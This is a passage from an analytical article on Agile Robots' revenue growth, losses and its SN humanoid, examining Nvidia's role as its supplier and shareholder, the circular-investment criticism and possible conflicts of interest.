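Much of the forecast growth comes from Agile's 2026 acquisition of Krause Automation, formerly the automation business of the German group Thyssenkrupp. Krause had annual revenue in the hundreds of millions of euros. If it contributed $250 million in 2026, for example, the rest of Agile would grow from $339 million to $440 million. That 30% growth is still good, but far below the doubling in total revenue. Investors also normally value the building of production lines, which is Krause's business, at a much lower multiple than robots with AI.

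Agile isn't yet profitable. Sacra gives a gross margin of about 32% for 2024, so about €64 million remained after the direct costs of the products. Research and development cost €83 million, which left a loss of about €19 million before the costs of sales staff and administration. The company expects to become profitable in 2028 or 2029.

The SN's own sales can't justify the valuation. Even 2,000 robots at $100,000 each would bring in only $200 million, and perhaps $64 million after direct costs if the margin matched the company's average. Its value to investors lies more in the research and data it might bring to Agile's factory robots. Stanciuc describes laboratories as places where the robot can generate real-world data. But a university doesn't have to share its recordings with Agile unless the purchase contract or a joint project requires it.

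Stanciuc reports that Chen told the New York Times the funding left Agile better placed to consider a stock market listing. A listing would help outsiders assess the company mainly by requiring regular accounts. These would probably have to separate revenue from acquisitions from organic growth, and might finally show how many humanoids Agile sells.

### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia supplies the SN's computer, helped choose its parts, develops its AI model and owns shares in its maker. Nobody has published how much it invested. SoftBank led the funding round, so Nvidia probably provided less than half of the money. Unless it already held shares, that would give it under 3% of Agile, which is too little for control.

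A round of this size usually takes more than three weeks to negotiate. Nvidia was therefore probably already considering the investment when Huang presented the SN in Berlin, though readers of the launch reports could not have known this.

Critics object to Nvidia's investments in its customers because the money can come back as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a company that then spends $100 million on Nvidia processors. Nvidia reports the purchase as revenue, although it provided the cash, and demand looks stronger than it is. Critics usually compare Nvidia with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent its customers money to buy its products around 2000 and took heavy losses when many of those customers failed.

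Nvidia answered this criticism in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said it did not depend on such arrangements for growth, that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. The last point is true of Agile, which sells to carmakers and electronics manufacturers and had substantial revenue before Nvidia became a shareholder.

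The sums are also much too small for the criticism to apply with any force here. When Nvidia launched the Jetson Thor module in August 2025, it charged $2,999 each for orders of at least 1,000:

2,000 modules × $2,999 = $5,998,000

At the 2025 price, the modules for all 2,000 robots would bring Nvidia about $6 million. That is about 0.005% of its revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026, which was $115.8 billion according to the news agency Xinhua. If the price of the module has doubled since 2025, the share would be about 0.01%.

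Agile also pays for computing to train its models, which could cost far more than the modules. But even if it had spent its entire 2024 research budget on Nvidia products, that would have been less than 0.1% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue.

Module sales can't be Nvidia's motive, then, and would remain a minor business even with far more robots. A million humanoids a year, each with a $3,000 module, would bring in $3 billion, less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. Nvidia stands to earn more from the computing that companies would need to train and simulate those robots. Getting into research laboratories early is a cheap way to influence which technology they choose, and a small stake in Agile would also gain value if the company succeeded.

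Nvidia's conflict of interest deserves more attention than the circular payments. The SN's status as a reference platform comes from Nvidia, which profits from the computer, the software and now, to a small extent, the robot, but a laboratory may mistake that status for a neutral technical recommendation. The new valuation is also weaker evidence than one set by investors without existing ties to Agile or Nvidia. SoftBank was already a shareholder, Nvidia is a supplier, and Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia jointly run the computing centre where Agile trained its first humanoid's AI.

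Nvidia has spread its support widely. It also backed NEURA, Agile's closest German competitor, in a round of up to $1.4 billion in June 2026, according to Sacra. Unitree supplies the body for Nvidia's other reference humanoid. Nvidia gains when any of these companies builds on its technology, so it has little reason to favour Agile over the others.

In March 2026, Agile also announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to use Gemini Robotics models in Agile's hardware, Sacra reports. If Agile offered those models for the SN, laboratories could compare them with GR00T on the same robot, and the investment would look less like a way to tie the robot to Nvidia.
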